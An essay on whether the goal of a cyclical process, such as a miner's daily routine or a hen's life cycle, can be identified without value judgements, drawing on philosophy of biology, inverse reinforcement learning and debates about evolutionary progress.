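# Can the goal of a cyclical process be identified without value judgements? From life cycles to inferring an agent's objectives

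## The argument and the ideas it uses

A cyclical process passes through the same stages in the same order again and again. For example, a miner at a remote camp works, eats and sleeps, in that order, every day for years. His work earns him supper, supper helps him sleep well, and sleep gives him the energy for his next shift. We could say that he works in order to eat, or that he eats in order to work. A complete diary of his days would fit both descriptions equally well, so it wouldn't show which stage the routine is for.

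Teleology means explaining something by what it is for, and what a process is for is called its end. Philosophers have argued about ends since antiquity, and biologists still do. *Goal attributions in biology* describes three ways to interpret statements that attribute goals to living things: as literally true, as an anthropomorphic bias, or as a useful heuristic. Since about 2000, artificial intelligence researchers have also had a practical interest in ends, because they write programs meant to infer a person's goals from their behaviour.

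Cycles are a difficult case for all of these people. According to one argument, an observer cannot identify the goal of a cycle without first judging which stage is worth reaching. If this is correct, someone with no view about what makes a day worthwhile could not work out the purpose of the miner's days from any record of them, however long.

### The argument in steps

1. In a cycle every stage leads to every other stage and, one turn later, back to itself. Work leads to supper, but so does sleep, by way of work. "It leads to supper" therefore cannot single supper out.
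2. Which stage comes last depends on where one starts counting. Start the miner's day with the shift and it finishes with sleep; start it with supper and it finishes with the shift.
3. An end is in any case more than a last stage. Processes stop at all sorts of points that they were not for.
4. So the order of events does not fix the end, and anyone who names one has added something to the record.
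5. What they have added is worth: a verdict that one stage is better than the others.

The conclusion is that an observer must first make a value judgement that one stage of the cycle is better than another, and then use that judgement to infer the goal.

A short search found no published work that puts the argument about cycles this way. The five steps combine ideas from several sources, and the whole argument should not be attributed to any of the writers below.

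Aristotle already linked ends to value in *Physics* II.2, where he discusses continuous changes that, unlike cycles, come to a stop. He first identifies the end of such a change with its last stage, then adds that a last stage can count as an end only if it is also the best. A poet had written of someone who has "the end for the sake of which he was born", and Aristotle calls the line absurd, presumably because the stage in question is death.

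Aristotle's passage concerns processes that have a last stage, so the observer only has to decide whether that stage is also the best. A cycle has no last stage, so the observer would have to compare all the stages and pick out the end by "best" alone, which is more than Aristotle asked of the criterion. Aristotle comes nearer to a loop in the next chapter, where hard work and fitness cause each other, one as the end and the other as the origin of the change. Fitness is evidently meant to be the end, but Aristotle does not explain how someone who did not already know this would find it out.

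In *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, an appendix to a book of 1790, Kant describes the food chain in two ways. In the first, plants exist for grazing animals, grazers for carnivores, and all of them for human use. In the second, which follows the naturalist Linnaeus, grazers exist to keep the plants from choking one another, carnivores to keep the grazers in check, and humans to maintain the balance by hunting. Humans are the end in the first description and a means in the second, though the facts about who eats whom are the same in both. This is the nearest precedent the search found, but it concerns a chain that can be read in either direction rather than a circle, and Kant does not conclude that a value judgement picks the direction. His reason for putting humans at the top is that they alone on earth form a concept of ends.

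Steps 1 to 4 look sound, provided that "the record" means only the order of events. What the miner does when the canteen is shut is a different kind of evidence. Step 5 is the weak point, because showing that something is missing does not show what it is. Worth would supply what is missing, but other things might too, and the argument does not rule them out.

The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that the cycle has a goal. Gontier (2023), in *Teleonomy as a problem of self-causation*, observes that people no longer think of spring as wanting to bring about summer; they look for the causes of the seasons outside the yearly cycle. Liking summer best is a value judgement about the stages of a cycle, but it doesn't make summer the goal of the year. So a value judgement is not sufficient to identify a cycle's goal, whether or not one is necessary.

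### Three meanings of "end"

Much of the argument's pull comes from the word "end", which covers several things that the miner's case pulls apart.

The end of a process can mean the point where it stops. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, complained that writers use the Greek word *telos* both for a goal and for mere termination. In the weaker usage, the telos of a rainstorm is the moment when it stops, and "Day is the telos of the night." Day and night form a cycle, so night is equally the telos of day. Finding an end of this kind takes no value judgement, only a starting point or, if the process stops for good, a record of where it stopped. But people who ask what the miner's routine is for want to know its purpose, not where it stops.

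"End" can also mean an effect that explains why the process exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) sets out a formula that the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s, in which the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Accounts in this family try to separate functions from lucky by-products. For example, noses hold up glasses, but they don't exist for that reason. If the mining company built the canteen and the bunkhouse to keep the pit staffed, then the routine exists because of the work it yields, and work is its end whether or not anyone approves of mining.

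Wright's formula, however, assigns too many functions when applied to a bare loop. Today's work is there because work leads to supper, without which the miner could not have gone on working, and supper is a consequence of work, so the formula makes supper the function of work. But the same reasoning applies to any two stages in either order, so it also makes work the function of supper. Something else has to determine which stage is the function of the other. In the camp it is the company's plan, which is not one of the stages.

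Finally, "end" can mean what an agent desires, where an agent is anything that chooses among actions. If the miner cares only about his supper and puts up with the rest, supper is his end, but not the camp's.

The miner's routine can therefore have three ends at once. It stopped when he died in his sleep, the company wanted the work, and he wanted the supper. Two people who disagree about which of these was "the" end may still agree on all the facts.

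### Whose value?

The meaning of "worth" in step 5 is just as unsettled. Most people will take "value judgement" to mean the observer's own opinion of the stages, and step 5 is least plausible on that reading. Suppose a visiting doctor thinks that sleep is the only decent part of the miner's day. The doctor's opinion gives nobody a reason to think that the company built the camp for sleeping or that the miner prefers sleep.

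A value judgement can also concern what is good for the system itself. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains that water is good for a plant because it promotes the plant's own interests, which do not depend on what any third party values. Bedau, who holds that goal-directedness itself involves value, thinks it fairly uncontroversial that one can find out whether a plant is flourishing by investigating the plant. If so, an observer who identifies an end on this basis relies on a value, but discovers that value much as one discovers a disease. The word "prior" in the argument's conclusion would then be wrong.

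A defender of the argument could fairly dispute which things have interests. A vortex over a bathtub drain needs a steady supply of water as much as a plant does, but Bedau denies that the water is good for the vortex. He concedes that explaining the difference between the two would take a theory of value.

The remaining source of value is the agent's preferences. Aristotle adds that it makes no difference whether we speak of the good itself or of the apparent good. If "apparent" means apparent to the one who acts, an observer can report that supper is the miner's end while thinking it a poor thing to live for. Identifying the end still involves a judgement of worth, but the miner makes that judgement and the observer has to discover it.

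The strength of the argument depends on what "goal" and "value judgement" mean. If a goal is a stopping point, the argument is mistaken. If a goal is an effect that explains why a process exists, the observer's tastes are irrelevant, but it remains an open question whether identifying the goal requires a judgement about what is good for the system. The argument is strongest if a goal is something an agent desires, because the observer doesn't know how the agent ranks the stages and may be tempted to substitute their own ranking.

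### Agents, rewards and inference from behaviour

Economists and computer scientists have both tried to recover desires from behaviour, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the two literatures side by side. In the models they describe, an agent meets one situation after another and has a choice of actions in each. Its policy is the rule that gives what it does in each situation, or with what probability. (Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations, which is not the sense here.)

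A reward function assigns a numerical score to situations or actions, and the model treats the agent as trying to accumulate as much reward as possible. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At a discount factor of one half, a supper two steps away is worth a quarter of a supper now. The miner's policy is his routine, and his reward function would score how much he gets out of each stage.

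Given a reward function and the rules by which one situation follows another, one can in principle compute the best policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, does the reverse and infers a reward function from observed behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relates IRL to the older idea of revealed preference in economics and psychology, and mentions the study of animal behaviour among its uses. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The routes Google recommended from these estimates were 16 to 24% better by Google's measure of quality.

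A version of step 4 applies to IRL. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states that, in a fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with one observed policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a reward of zero for everything always fits. If the miner gains nothing from anything he does, no routine is better than his current one. A reward function is identifiable if the data determine it, apart from differences declared unimportant, and behaviour alone generally doesn't determine it.

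All of this also applies to processes that aren't cycles. But a cycle has no last step, so we can't simply guess that the last step was the goal. If someone walks to a shop, buys bread, goes home and eats it, we can guess that they wanted to eat, and we will usually be right.

### What might replace a value judgement

Step 5 fails if an observer can break the tie between stages without judging their worth. There are four main ways an observer might do this.

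- History. A selected effect is an effect of a trait that explains, through natural selection, why the trait exists now. Past events give that effect a standing which the trait's other effects lack, much as the company's plan does for work in the camp. One difficulty is how far back to look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of feathers, which may have spread through mating displays, then helped to keep their owners warm, and only later served for flight.
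- Causal structure. A heart pumps blood, which keeps the body going, and the body keeps the heart going. Organisational accounts of function rest on loops of this sort and make no appeal to ancestry. Some of them look for closure of constraints, an arrangement in which a system's processes maintain the very structures that channel them. This may turn out to favour the whole loop over any one stage of it.
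- Restrictions on the model. An observer can assume that the agent is rational, that its discount factor has a certain value, or that only one stage carries any reward. Each assumption cuts down the number of reward functions that fit. They are not equally innocent. To assume that the miner plans sensibly is not to rank supper above sleep, whereas to assume that all the reward sits on supper comes very close.
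- Experiment. Serve the miner his supper whether or not he has worked, and see whether he still goes to the pit. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* cites a result that an observer who can design a sequence of tasks for a person can identify that person's reward function. The result also assumes that the person is fully rational, so it combines an experiment with a restriction on the model.

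The best support for step 5 concerns that assumption of rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour, well or badly. Different pairs can produce the same policy. A miner who loves his supper and plans well would keep the same diary as one who loathes it and reliably does the opposite of what would suit him. Watching the agent in more environments does not show which pair is the true one. Preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem either, because simplicity does not distinguish the true pair from others that would serve the agent badly if someone acted on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative" assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

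This is close to the conclusion of the argument about cycles, but it applies to any behaviour, cyclical or not. However, the assumptions that would help need not be value judgements about the stages. One might assume that people seldom act directly against their own wishes, or that a person who regrets a choice has probably made a mistake. Neither assumption ranks supper above sleep, so neither is a prior value judgement in the sense of step 5, though both go beyond what the miner's diary records.

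## The hen and the egg: does a life cycle have an end stage?

A hen lays an egg, the egg hatches into a chick, and the chick grows into a hen that lays more eggs. Most people who describe this cycle treat the hen as its goal and the egg as the means. In the 1870s the English novelist Samuel Butler reversed this, writing that "a hen is only an egg's way of making another egg", a remark he believed others had often made before. Both descriptions fit the same facts about laying and hatching.

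In the miner's camp, work was the goal of the routine because the company planned it that way. Selective breeding aside, nobody planned the hen's life cycle. An observer who thinks the cycle exists for the sake of one stage must therefore find some other fact that favours that stage, or admit to a preference.

Butler asked why people say that the hen lays the egg and never that the egg lays the hen, and he suspected a preference for the hen. He answered, half-jokingly, that the egg doesn't cackle when it has laid the hen, and that people are too conceited to notice anything that doesn't remind them of themselves, hurt them or profit them. If that is why people treat the hen as the end stage, then step 5 of the argument describes this case well, because the observer has ranked the stages first and inferred the purpose from that ranking. But Butler was guessing about psychology, and biologists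 have had other reasons for putting the adult at the end.

### The adult as the goal of development

Some of these reasons are practical. Naturalists recognise most species by their adults. Adults are usually the ones that breed, and in familiar birds and mammals the adult stage also lasts the longest. Another reason is more theoretical. Mayr counted the growth of an embryo among goal-directed processes. In *Goal attributions in biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha explains that Mayr identified such processes by two features: they stop when they reach their endpoint, and an evolved programme, often a purely genetic one, guides them there. Growth that slows and stops at adulthood seems to fit this description.

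In *Understanding Development*, the zoologist Alessandro Minelli uses the term "adultocentrism" for the assumption that embryos, larvae and juveniles are only steps towards an adult. In the opening chapter, *Defining Development, if Possible* (2021), he objects that this assumption slips a purpose into development and that it does not fit many organisms. The first objection does little to settle the question here, because whether a life cycle has a purpose is the point in dispute. The second rests on evidence from animals that anyone can observe.

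A typical newt starts as a gilled larva in water and turns into an adult that walks on land and breathes through its lungs and skin. Some newts instead keep their larval shape, continue growing, and breed, so they complete the life cycle without becoming what the standard terminology calls an adult. Minelli also discusses a small beetle, *Trogoderma glabrum*. A well-fed larva matures after five or six stages, but a starving one can keep moulting for years, getting slightly smaller each time. Even without starvation, the larval stage can take up most of an animal's life. Many mayflies spend a year or so as larvae in a stream and then live for a day or two as winged adults that cannot feed. If the longest stage counted as the end of the cycle, the mayfly's end stage would be the larva, and the adult would be only a means of producing more larvae.

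These animals show that several features that coincide in the hen can occur separately: the last body form, the breeding stage, the longest stage, and the end of growth. This doesn't prove that the hen is not the end of her own cycle. Some newts breed before reaching the last body form, while they still have gills. Giraffes and elephants, which Minelli mentions as mammals that grow all their lives, keep growing after they mature. Someone who calls the adult the goal has to say which of these features makes it the goal. The obvious choice is breeding, in which case the gilled newts have reached the goal too. But Butler's reversal also starts from breeding, since a breeding hen produces an egg.

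Minelli would rather not pick any point as the start or end of the cycle. He quotes the nineteenth-century physiologist Claude Bernard, who thought that we never witness the birth of a new being, only "a periodic continuation". Minelli compares development to a game of chess, in which every position depends on the moves before it, but in development the board is never cleared between generations. His earlier book, *The Development of Animal Form*, likewise treats development as never-ending change that extends beyond a single generation.

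Giving up ends is harder than this suggests. In *Removing Finalism from Developmental Biology*, a review of that earlier book, Mabee (2004) describes how Minelli reinterprets the cartilage that comes before bone in an embryo. Biologists usually regard it as scaffolding for the later skeleton. Minelli thinks it is there because it suits the embryo at that moment, though Mabee objects that he gives no clear test for whether a structure suits a stage. Minelli also proposes that skeletons first evolved to control cell division, and so to keep a growing body stable, rather than to help adults move. This replaces a purpose in the adult with one in the growing animal. But it is still a claim about the past that evidence could support or undermine, unlike a mere preference for hens over eggs.

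### Genes, nests and what gets copied

The best-known modern version of Butler's remark replaces the egg with the gene, so that a hen is her genes' way of making more genes. In *Growing Up in Ethology*, a memoir published by Edge, the zoologist Richard Dawkins recalls telling students in his 1966 Oxford lectures on animal behaviour that the body was a throwaway receptacle for immortal genes. He had been reading William Hamilton's new work on how genes can spread by making animals help their relatives.

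Patrick Bateson, who studied animal behaviour at Cambridge, objected in the 1970s that one could equally call a bird a nest's way of making another nest. The nest shelters the eggs, the chicks grow up in it, and one of them later builds another nest. There would be no bird without the nest, just as there would be none without the genes, so being necessary to the cycle is not enough to make genes its end.

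Dawkins replied that the two cases differ in whether a change is passed on. A bird's descendants may inherit copies of a mutated gene, but if she weaves a piece of blue string into her nest, her chicks will not grow up to build with blue string because of it. A new style of nest will persist across generations if a mutated gene caused it, but then the gene is what the birds have passed on.

This is a good reply to Bateson, and it needs no value judgement. In principle, it can be tested by changing one thing in the cycle and checking whether the same change appears one turn later. The result may vary between species. If chicks learned from their own nest what to build with, the blue string would come back. *Behaviour, Development and Evolution* (Bateson, 2017) mentions a real case of inheritance outside the genes, in which young acquire their mother's distinctive smell along with the skin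 bacteria that produce it.

But the test does not show whether the hen or the egg is the end stage. Neither a dent in an eggshell nor a hen's broken toe reappears in the next generation. A mutation in the cells that give rise to eggs can reappear, whether it arose before or after hatching. The genes are present in the egg, the chick and the hen, so they are not a stage of the cycle. Even if they were its end, the cycle would have no end stage.

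Something can also be copied without being a goal. A misprint might survive ten editions of a cookery book, but no one would call it the book's purpose. Bateson illustrates the difference with biscuits. Shoppers choose the biscuits they like, and the recipe spreads as a result, though nobody is choosing a line of the recipe. We can know that people select the biscuit and that the recipe lasts without knowing what the baking is for.

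Bateson tolerates talk of selfish genes. He thinks people cope with complicated systems by attributing intentions to them, as when a weather forecaster describes a depression as trying to move in from the west. But he worries that such talk directs attention to endpoints and away from how things reach them. He also denies that it merely restates what geneticists say. A population geneticist always compares one version of a gene with another and asks what difference it makes, whereas talk of a selfish gene treats a gene as an agent, without comparing it with anything. Dawkins's answer about the nest is the geneticist's kind, since it concerns differences and whether they recur, and the word "goal" enters only when the gene is treated as an agent.

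### Selected effects

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander derived purposes from evolution more carefully by repairing Larry Wright's formula, which made every stage of a bare loop the function of every other. They tied the word "because" in the formula to natural selection. Their accounts differ in detail, but a hen sitting on her eggs shows how the analysis works.

Sitting warms the eggs, flattens the straw and leaves the hen hungry. To find its function, we suppose that some of the hen's ancestors sat more steadily than others and that their offspring tended to inherit the difference. We then ask which effect of sitting led the steadier sitters to leave more descendants. Presumably it was the warmth, so the habit spread because it warmed the eggs, and that is why hens have it now. Warming the eggs is therefore a selected effect of sitting, and so its function, while the flattened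 straw is a by-product.

The function comes from this history, not from present success. When a hen sits on a china egg, the function of her sitting is still to warm eggs. Millikan stressed this point because some traits hardly ever perform their function. Almost every sperm cell, for example, fails to fertilise an egg.

The observer never has to think that warm eggs are a good thing, because "left more descendants" is a count. But as Okasha points out, if a behaviour leads to one result, and that result leads to a second that raises fitness, then the first result raises fitness too. Sitting warms the eggs, warm eggs hatch, and hatched chicks may live to breed. Biologists who name one link as "the" function are choosing, partly by convention, where to cut the chain, and they can do so without judging hatching to be better than warmth.

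A behaviour's function also need not be its goal. Okasha discusses Wright's example of freshwater plankton that rise and sink each day. Experiments with artificial light show that they move to keep the brightness around them roughly constant, which Wright regarded as the goal. But the function is the effect for which the movement was selected, and in ancestral plankton that was probably something correlated with light levels, such as escaping predators. Inferring the goal from the function, or the function from the goal, would therefore give the wrong answer.

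Applied part by part to the whole cycle, the analysis gives functions that point in both directions. The yolk feeds an embryo that may become a hen, and the shell protects it. The hen's ovary makes eggs. So the egg has parts that are for making hens, and the hen has parts that are for making eggs. Butler's sentence and the ordinary one he reversed are each true of some parts and false of others.

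One might hope that adding up all the parts would tip the balance. Some invented figures show why it doesn't. Suppose that one egg in twenty survives to become a laying hen and that each hen lays twenty eggs in her life (and ignore the cocks). A hen's twenty eggs yield one hen, so she replaces herself exactly. An egg has a one in twenty chance of yielding twenty eggs, so on average it replaces itself too. In general, if a fraction *s* of eggs survive and each hen lays *f* of them, then

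hens per hen = *f* × *s*, and eggs per egg = *s* × *f*.

A tougher shell that doubled *s* would double both numbers, and so would a better ovary that doubled *f*. Natural selection depends on the product of *s* and *f*, which is the same whichever stage one starts counting from. A cycle spreads by producing more copies of itself, and no stage is more the purpose of that copying than any other.

The stages do differ in what the statistician R. A. Fisher called reproductive value, a measure of how much of the future population is likely to descend from a given individual. In the flock just described, a laying hen has the same reproductive value as twenty new-laid eggs, because only one egg in twenty becomes a laying hen. Despite its name, the measure requires no value judgement, but it can't identify the end of the cycle, because a scarce and indispensable means would score as highly as an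 end.

Okasha describes another way evolutionary biologists talk about purposes. They treat the whole organism as if it were an agent whose goal is to survive and reproduce, or to maximise its fitness, with its traits as the instruments. (He rejects the separate idea that evolution itself has a goal.) This way of talking has a factual condition, which he calls unity of purpose: the traits must have evolved because they contribute to the same overall goal. The condition isn't always met. For example, one liver fluke gets from an ant into a sheep by making the ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it. The climb advances the fluke's life cycle but ruins the ant's, so a biologist who assumed that everything the ant did was for its own benefit would struggle to explain it.

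Where the condition holds, as it roughly does for most animals, Okasha thinks that treating an organism as an agent captures a real pattern, even though the agency is metaphorical. So a hen has a goal of a sort, and a biologist can identify it without judging it to be good. But the goal is to leave descendants, and the arithmetic above applies to it, so nobody can say whether those descendants are "really" hens or eggs.

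### The pattern of a life

Michael Thompson and Philippa Foot, two philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle, attribute purposes to living things without appealing to their ancestry. They start from how people describe an animal. To see that a hen is eating, and not merely moving grit and grain into her throat, one already has to connect what she is doing with digestion and nourishment, and so with the life of a hen. According to Thompson and Foot, anyone who studies living things relies on general statements about such lives, like "hens sit on their eggs until they hatch", and these statements involve purposes, in this case keeping the eggs warm.

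These statements can be true even when many or most members of the species don't fit them. Hens sit on their eggs, although many modern laying breeds hardly ever do. Frogspawn hatches into tadpoles and tadpoles turn into frogs, although most frogspawn never gets that far. We can also use the general statement to judge individuals. Given that tadpoles turn into frogs, we can say that something has gone wrong with a tadpole that cannot grow legs.

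Foot cautions that the purpose of an animal's behaviour need not be the animal's own. The purpose of some birds' flight south is to reach insects, but the birds do not have this as their own end. Foot thus separates the pattern of a life from anything an animal wants.

Thompson and Foot appear to be right that no stage of a life cycle ranks above the others. Thompson writes that judgements of purpose express "relations of dependence" among the parts and phases of a kind of life, and in a cycle these relations form a loop. We can say that hens sit so that eggs will hatch, and that the embryo feeds on yolk so that it can grow, without naming a final purpose that both activities serve. The only biological answer to what reproduction is for seems to be more reproduction, which repeats the cycle, so reproduction does not seem to be the final purpose that many Darwinians would take it to be. Whether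 the loop as a whole could have the end of keeping itself going is a further question.

Their pattern is less clearly free of evaluation. Something other than frequency must determine what belongs to it. Herons probably eat more tadpoles than ever become frogs, so we need to explain why "tadpoles feed herons" is not part of how frogs live.

The natural answer is that getting eaten does not help carry a frog's life on to its next phase. This is a causal criterion, and an observer can apply it without caring about frogs. It favours the frog over the heron only because the question was about frogs. In an account of how herons live, the same meal would count as a success. Kant's food chain could be read in two directions for much the same reason. So the pattern contains a standard by which an individual life can go well or badly, and this standard depends on the kind of animal under discussion,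 not on the observer's taste. It also doesn't rank the tadpole below the frog, so it is not the prior value judgement that step 5 requires.

Minelli's newts are a harder test. A newt that breeds while it still has gills could be living one of two normal newt lives, or it could have failed to mature. By the causal criterion it has not failed, since it produces more newts. The starving beetle larva also meets the criterion, because it can start growing again when food returns. Anyone who calls the gilled newt defective needs a further reason to treat the land-going form as the proper one. That reason might simply be a preference for animals that complete their development, in which case the choice of end stage would depend on a value judgement, as the argument alleges. Thompson and Foot's method neither requires nor prevents this judgement. A biologist who already thinks of the adult as the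 true newt can write that preference into the general statement and then treat it as a fact about newts.

### Does anything in the egg aim at a hen?

The adult could also be the goal of development if something in the egg represented a hen in the way a builder has a shed in mind. The shed is the goal because the builder's idea of it guides the work, whatever other people think of the shed. A comparable representation in the egg would let us identify the goal without ranking the stages.

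Okasha's verdicts on which goal attributions are objective depend largely on whether the thing in question acts on inner representations of what it wants. He thinks some animals probably do, so it can be literally true that they have goals. A hen may want to get back to her nest, but that goal of hers would not tell us what her life cycle is for.

Okasha is more sceptical about processes such as the growth of an embryo. Philosophers and biologists have grouped embryonic growth with temperature control, migration and the writing of articles, but explaining how one of these works doesn't help to explain the others. The only thing they share may be that people, who tend from an early age to see purposes everywhere, react to them all in the same way. Okasha also holds that a process's actual behaviour heavily underdetermines its goal, which extends step 4 of the argument to processes that are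 not cycles. In his view, the goals of such processes could be objective only if the processes shared some internal feature. The best candidate is a state that represents the endpoint and helps to bring it about.

Mayr's talk of a programme suggests that the genes could be such a state, and Minelli quotes the geneticist Eric Davidson describing development as the execution of a genetic programme for constructing an organism. Okasha considers the programme at best a metaphor, because what genes do depends so much on the conditions around them. Bateson objects to the blueprint metaphor on similar grounds, since a builder can find any room of a finished house on the plan, but no one can match an animal's habits to its genes one by one. Okasha finds the idea of representation more promising than the idea of a programme, but notes that it is much more controversial for genes than for brains.

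Even if this argument succeeded, it would not show that the hen, rather than the egg, is the goal. The genes that help build her legs and feathers belong to the same set as those that help build her ovary and form the yolk and shell of her eggs. If the set represents a hen, it represents the next egg just as well. Mayr's other mark of a goal, that the process stops once the goal is reached, doesn't single out the hen either, because a hen that has finished growing starts to lay eggs.

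## Does evolution have a destination?

The hen's life cycle repeats, but never exactly. Going back in time, her ancestors include small feathered dinosaurs, fish and, eventually, single cells. Her lineage has changed greatly since then, and many people have thought it was heading toward a particular destination.

A lineage does not repeat itself, so the argument about cycles applies to it only in a weaker form. Fish led to hens, but hens do not lead back to fish, so the order is the same wherever one starts counting. The claim that a goal is more than a last stage still applies. A lineage may show a trend, but a trend only establishes a direction. A man walking north out of town may be heading for the next village or the coast, or he may just be walking for exercise.

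### Progress, purpose and teleological laws

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer wanted a definition of progress that did not depend on anyone's preferences. In his 1857 essay *Progress: Its Law and Cause*, he complained that people count a change as progress only because it adds to human happiness. He called this view "teleological" and proposed to study the changes "apart from our interests". He thought geologists, for example, should not describe the Earth's history as progress merely because it made the planet habitable for people.

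Spencer set aside human interests and found the same change everywhere, from the uniform to the varied. Embryologists had shown that an embryo starts out nearly uniform, then divides into two unlike parts, which divide again until there is an animal with organs. Spencer thought that the Earth, living things, societies, languages and the arts all developed in this way. For example, a tribe whose members all do the same work becomes a nation that makes its calico in one county and its woollens in another.

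This gives evolution a direction that an observer can check without approving of it. Spencer also asked where evolution led, and argued in *First Principles* that parts keep becoming more varied only while some of the forces acting on them remain unbalanced. A young animal takes in more than it uses, an adult takes in about as much as it uses, and death is the final balance. The Sun is running down too, so "the end of all the transformations we have traced, is quiescence." Quiescence is an end in the sense of a stopping point, but few people would call it a purpose.

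Spencer then speculated that this state of rest might not last. Stars in a cluster could collide and scatter into gas, and the gas could gather into new stars, so that evolution and dissolution alternated indefinitely. He admitted that this could happen only if the stars' energy was not permanently lost, which nobody could establish. If he was right, the universe is itself a cycle, and the argument about cycles applies fully to it.

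By the 1930s several British scientists and churchmen had restored the purpose that Spencer left out of evolution. Bertrand Russell's *Religion and Science* (1935) gives a hostile but orderly account of their views. They believed that evolution moves towards something ethically valuable, which in some way explains the whole process. The biologist J. Arthur Thomson held that science cannot answer the question "why?" and that religion can. In the theistic version, God foresaw a good result and laid down the laws of nature to bring it about. In the pantheistic version, the plan belongs to the universe itself.

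The philosopher Samuel Alexander defended a third version, which has no planner. Matter came first, then life, then mind, and Alexander saw no reason for the series to stop there. He called the next quality "deity". He thought the world was on its way to producing God, rather than having been created by God.

If the theistic version is true, evolution has an end in the same way the mining camp did, because somebody planned it. The plan would be a fact about the past, and an observer could report it without sharing God's preferences. But there is no written record of the plan, and believers usually infer what God intended by asking which results are good. Their inference therefore depends on a value judgement, and bad results count against that inference. E. W. Barnes, the bishop whose version Russell examines, conceded that the amount of evil in the world was the chief argument against Christian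 theism.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel, an atheist, revived the idea of purpose without a planner in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). He doubted that physics and natural selection alone could make it likely that matter would produce conscious, reasoning creatures. He suggested that nature might also contain teleological laws, an idea he took from the philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan.

Suppose the ordinary laws of physics allow ten equally likely futures for a pool of chemicals, and only one of them leads towards a living cell. A teleological law would raise the probability of that future from one in ten to, say, one in five, because of where it leads. This bias would be a basic fact about nature, like the strength of gravity, and would not require anything in the pool to want or foresee the cell.

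The clearest version of the claim that evolution has a destination is that some outcome changes the odds of the steps leading to it. In principle, a physicist could identify such an outcome by counting how often each future occurs, without judging any of them to be good. Nagel offered no such count. He presented teleological laws as a possibility worth taking seriously because of what he thought other theories had failed to explain.

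### Decline, and the word "better"

Russell thought Alexander's reasoning "extraordinarily thin". If three stages have already appeared, a fourth, deity, may well follow, but a fifth and a sixth may follow too, so deity need not be the last. Alexander's prediction of deity also conflicts with his view that no one can predict the novelties evolution produces.

Russell complained more broadly that believers in a cosmic purpose always expect the world to keep evolving in the direction it has taken so far. He had addressed that expectation in a 1914 lecture, *On Scientific Method in Philosophy*. A visitor from another planet who watched one boy grow up to twenty-one, and met no other human, might conclude that people become taller and wiser without limit. The history of life on Earth is likewise a small sample, and Russell saw no reason to think it typical.

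T. H. Huxley, the zoologist who publicly defended Darwin, had already included decline in his account of evolution. In his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), he follows a bean as it grows into a plant with leaves, flowers and fruit, then withers, leaving more beans. He compares this to the rise and fall of a stone thrown from a sling, and also sees cyclical change in rivers and dynasties. But he writes of the "appearance" of cyclical evolution, and explains in a note that the course of life is not exactly a cycle that returns to its starting point. In most organisms, one part of the germ builds a body that dies, while another part stays almost unchanged and passes to the offspring. Huxley likens the line of descent to the runner of a strawberry plant, which can keep growing while the plants along it live and die.

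In Huxley's account, the runner need not rise and fall as the individual plants do. He nevertheless expected life on Earth as a whole to rise and fall once, reaching a summit after millions of years on "the upward road" and then starting down.

On such a path, simple forms come both first and last, with complex ones in between. Someone who says that evolution was for the sake of the most complex forms has chosen an earlier stage over the last one, and the order of events cannot be the reason for that choice. Aristotle's criterion, that an end must be the best stage, would supply a reason. While complexity is still increasing, the latest stage is also the supposed best one, so it is easy to rely on Aristotle's criterion without noticing.

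Huxley also warned that "fittest" sounds like "best", but which organisms are fittest depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that colour snow red. Ten years later, in *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore raised the same objection to Spencer's use of "more evolved" as if it meant "higher". Moore argued that Darwin's theory would explain equally well how a species we think far lower came to outlive us.

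Moore did not deny that evolution has been progress. He allowed that someone could believe this without committing a fallacy, but called the belief "an independent ethical judgment", which information about what came later could not supply. He also acknowledged that Spencer mostly held a different view, that more evolved conduct is better only if life brings more pleasure than pain. That is a separate premise about value, and Moore complained that Spencer had hardly argued for it.

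Russell made this point as a joke in *Our Knowledge of the External World* (1914). He wrote that philosophers thought the process that led from the amoeba to man was obviously progress, "though whether the amoeba would agree with this opinion is not known." Even if amoebas have no opinions, calling the process progress is still the philosophers' own judgement.

Russell also asked why the best things in the world's history should come late rather than early. He aimed this question more narrowly, at pantheists who believe that time is not ultimately real and for whom the reverse order should have done just as well. It is not a problem for Alexander, who insisted that time is real, or for Nagel, whose laws need a before and an after.

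The geneticist Francisco Ayala made the same separation as Moore, but within biology. In his later essays on progress, he argued that the word "progress" combines a claim about direction with a claim about improvement, so a biologist who uses it must supply a standard of value. The standard need not be a moral one. Ayala thought it useful to rank organisms by how well they obtain and process information about their surroundings, which puts animals above plants and people at the top. He did not claim that anything in nature makes this standard better than others. Ranking organisms by their numbers would put bacteria far above people.

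In *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (1970), Ayala says that eyes are for seeing and that natural selection has reproductive fitness as its goal. He denies only that evolution is directed towards any particular kind of organism. Selection fits a population to its current conditions, which may not last, and most past species have died out without descendants.

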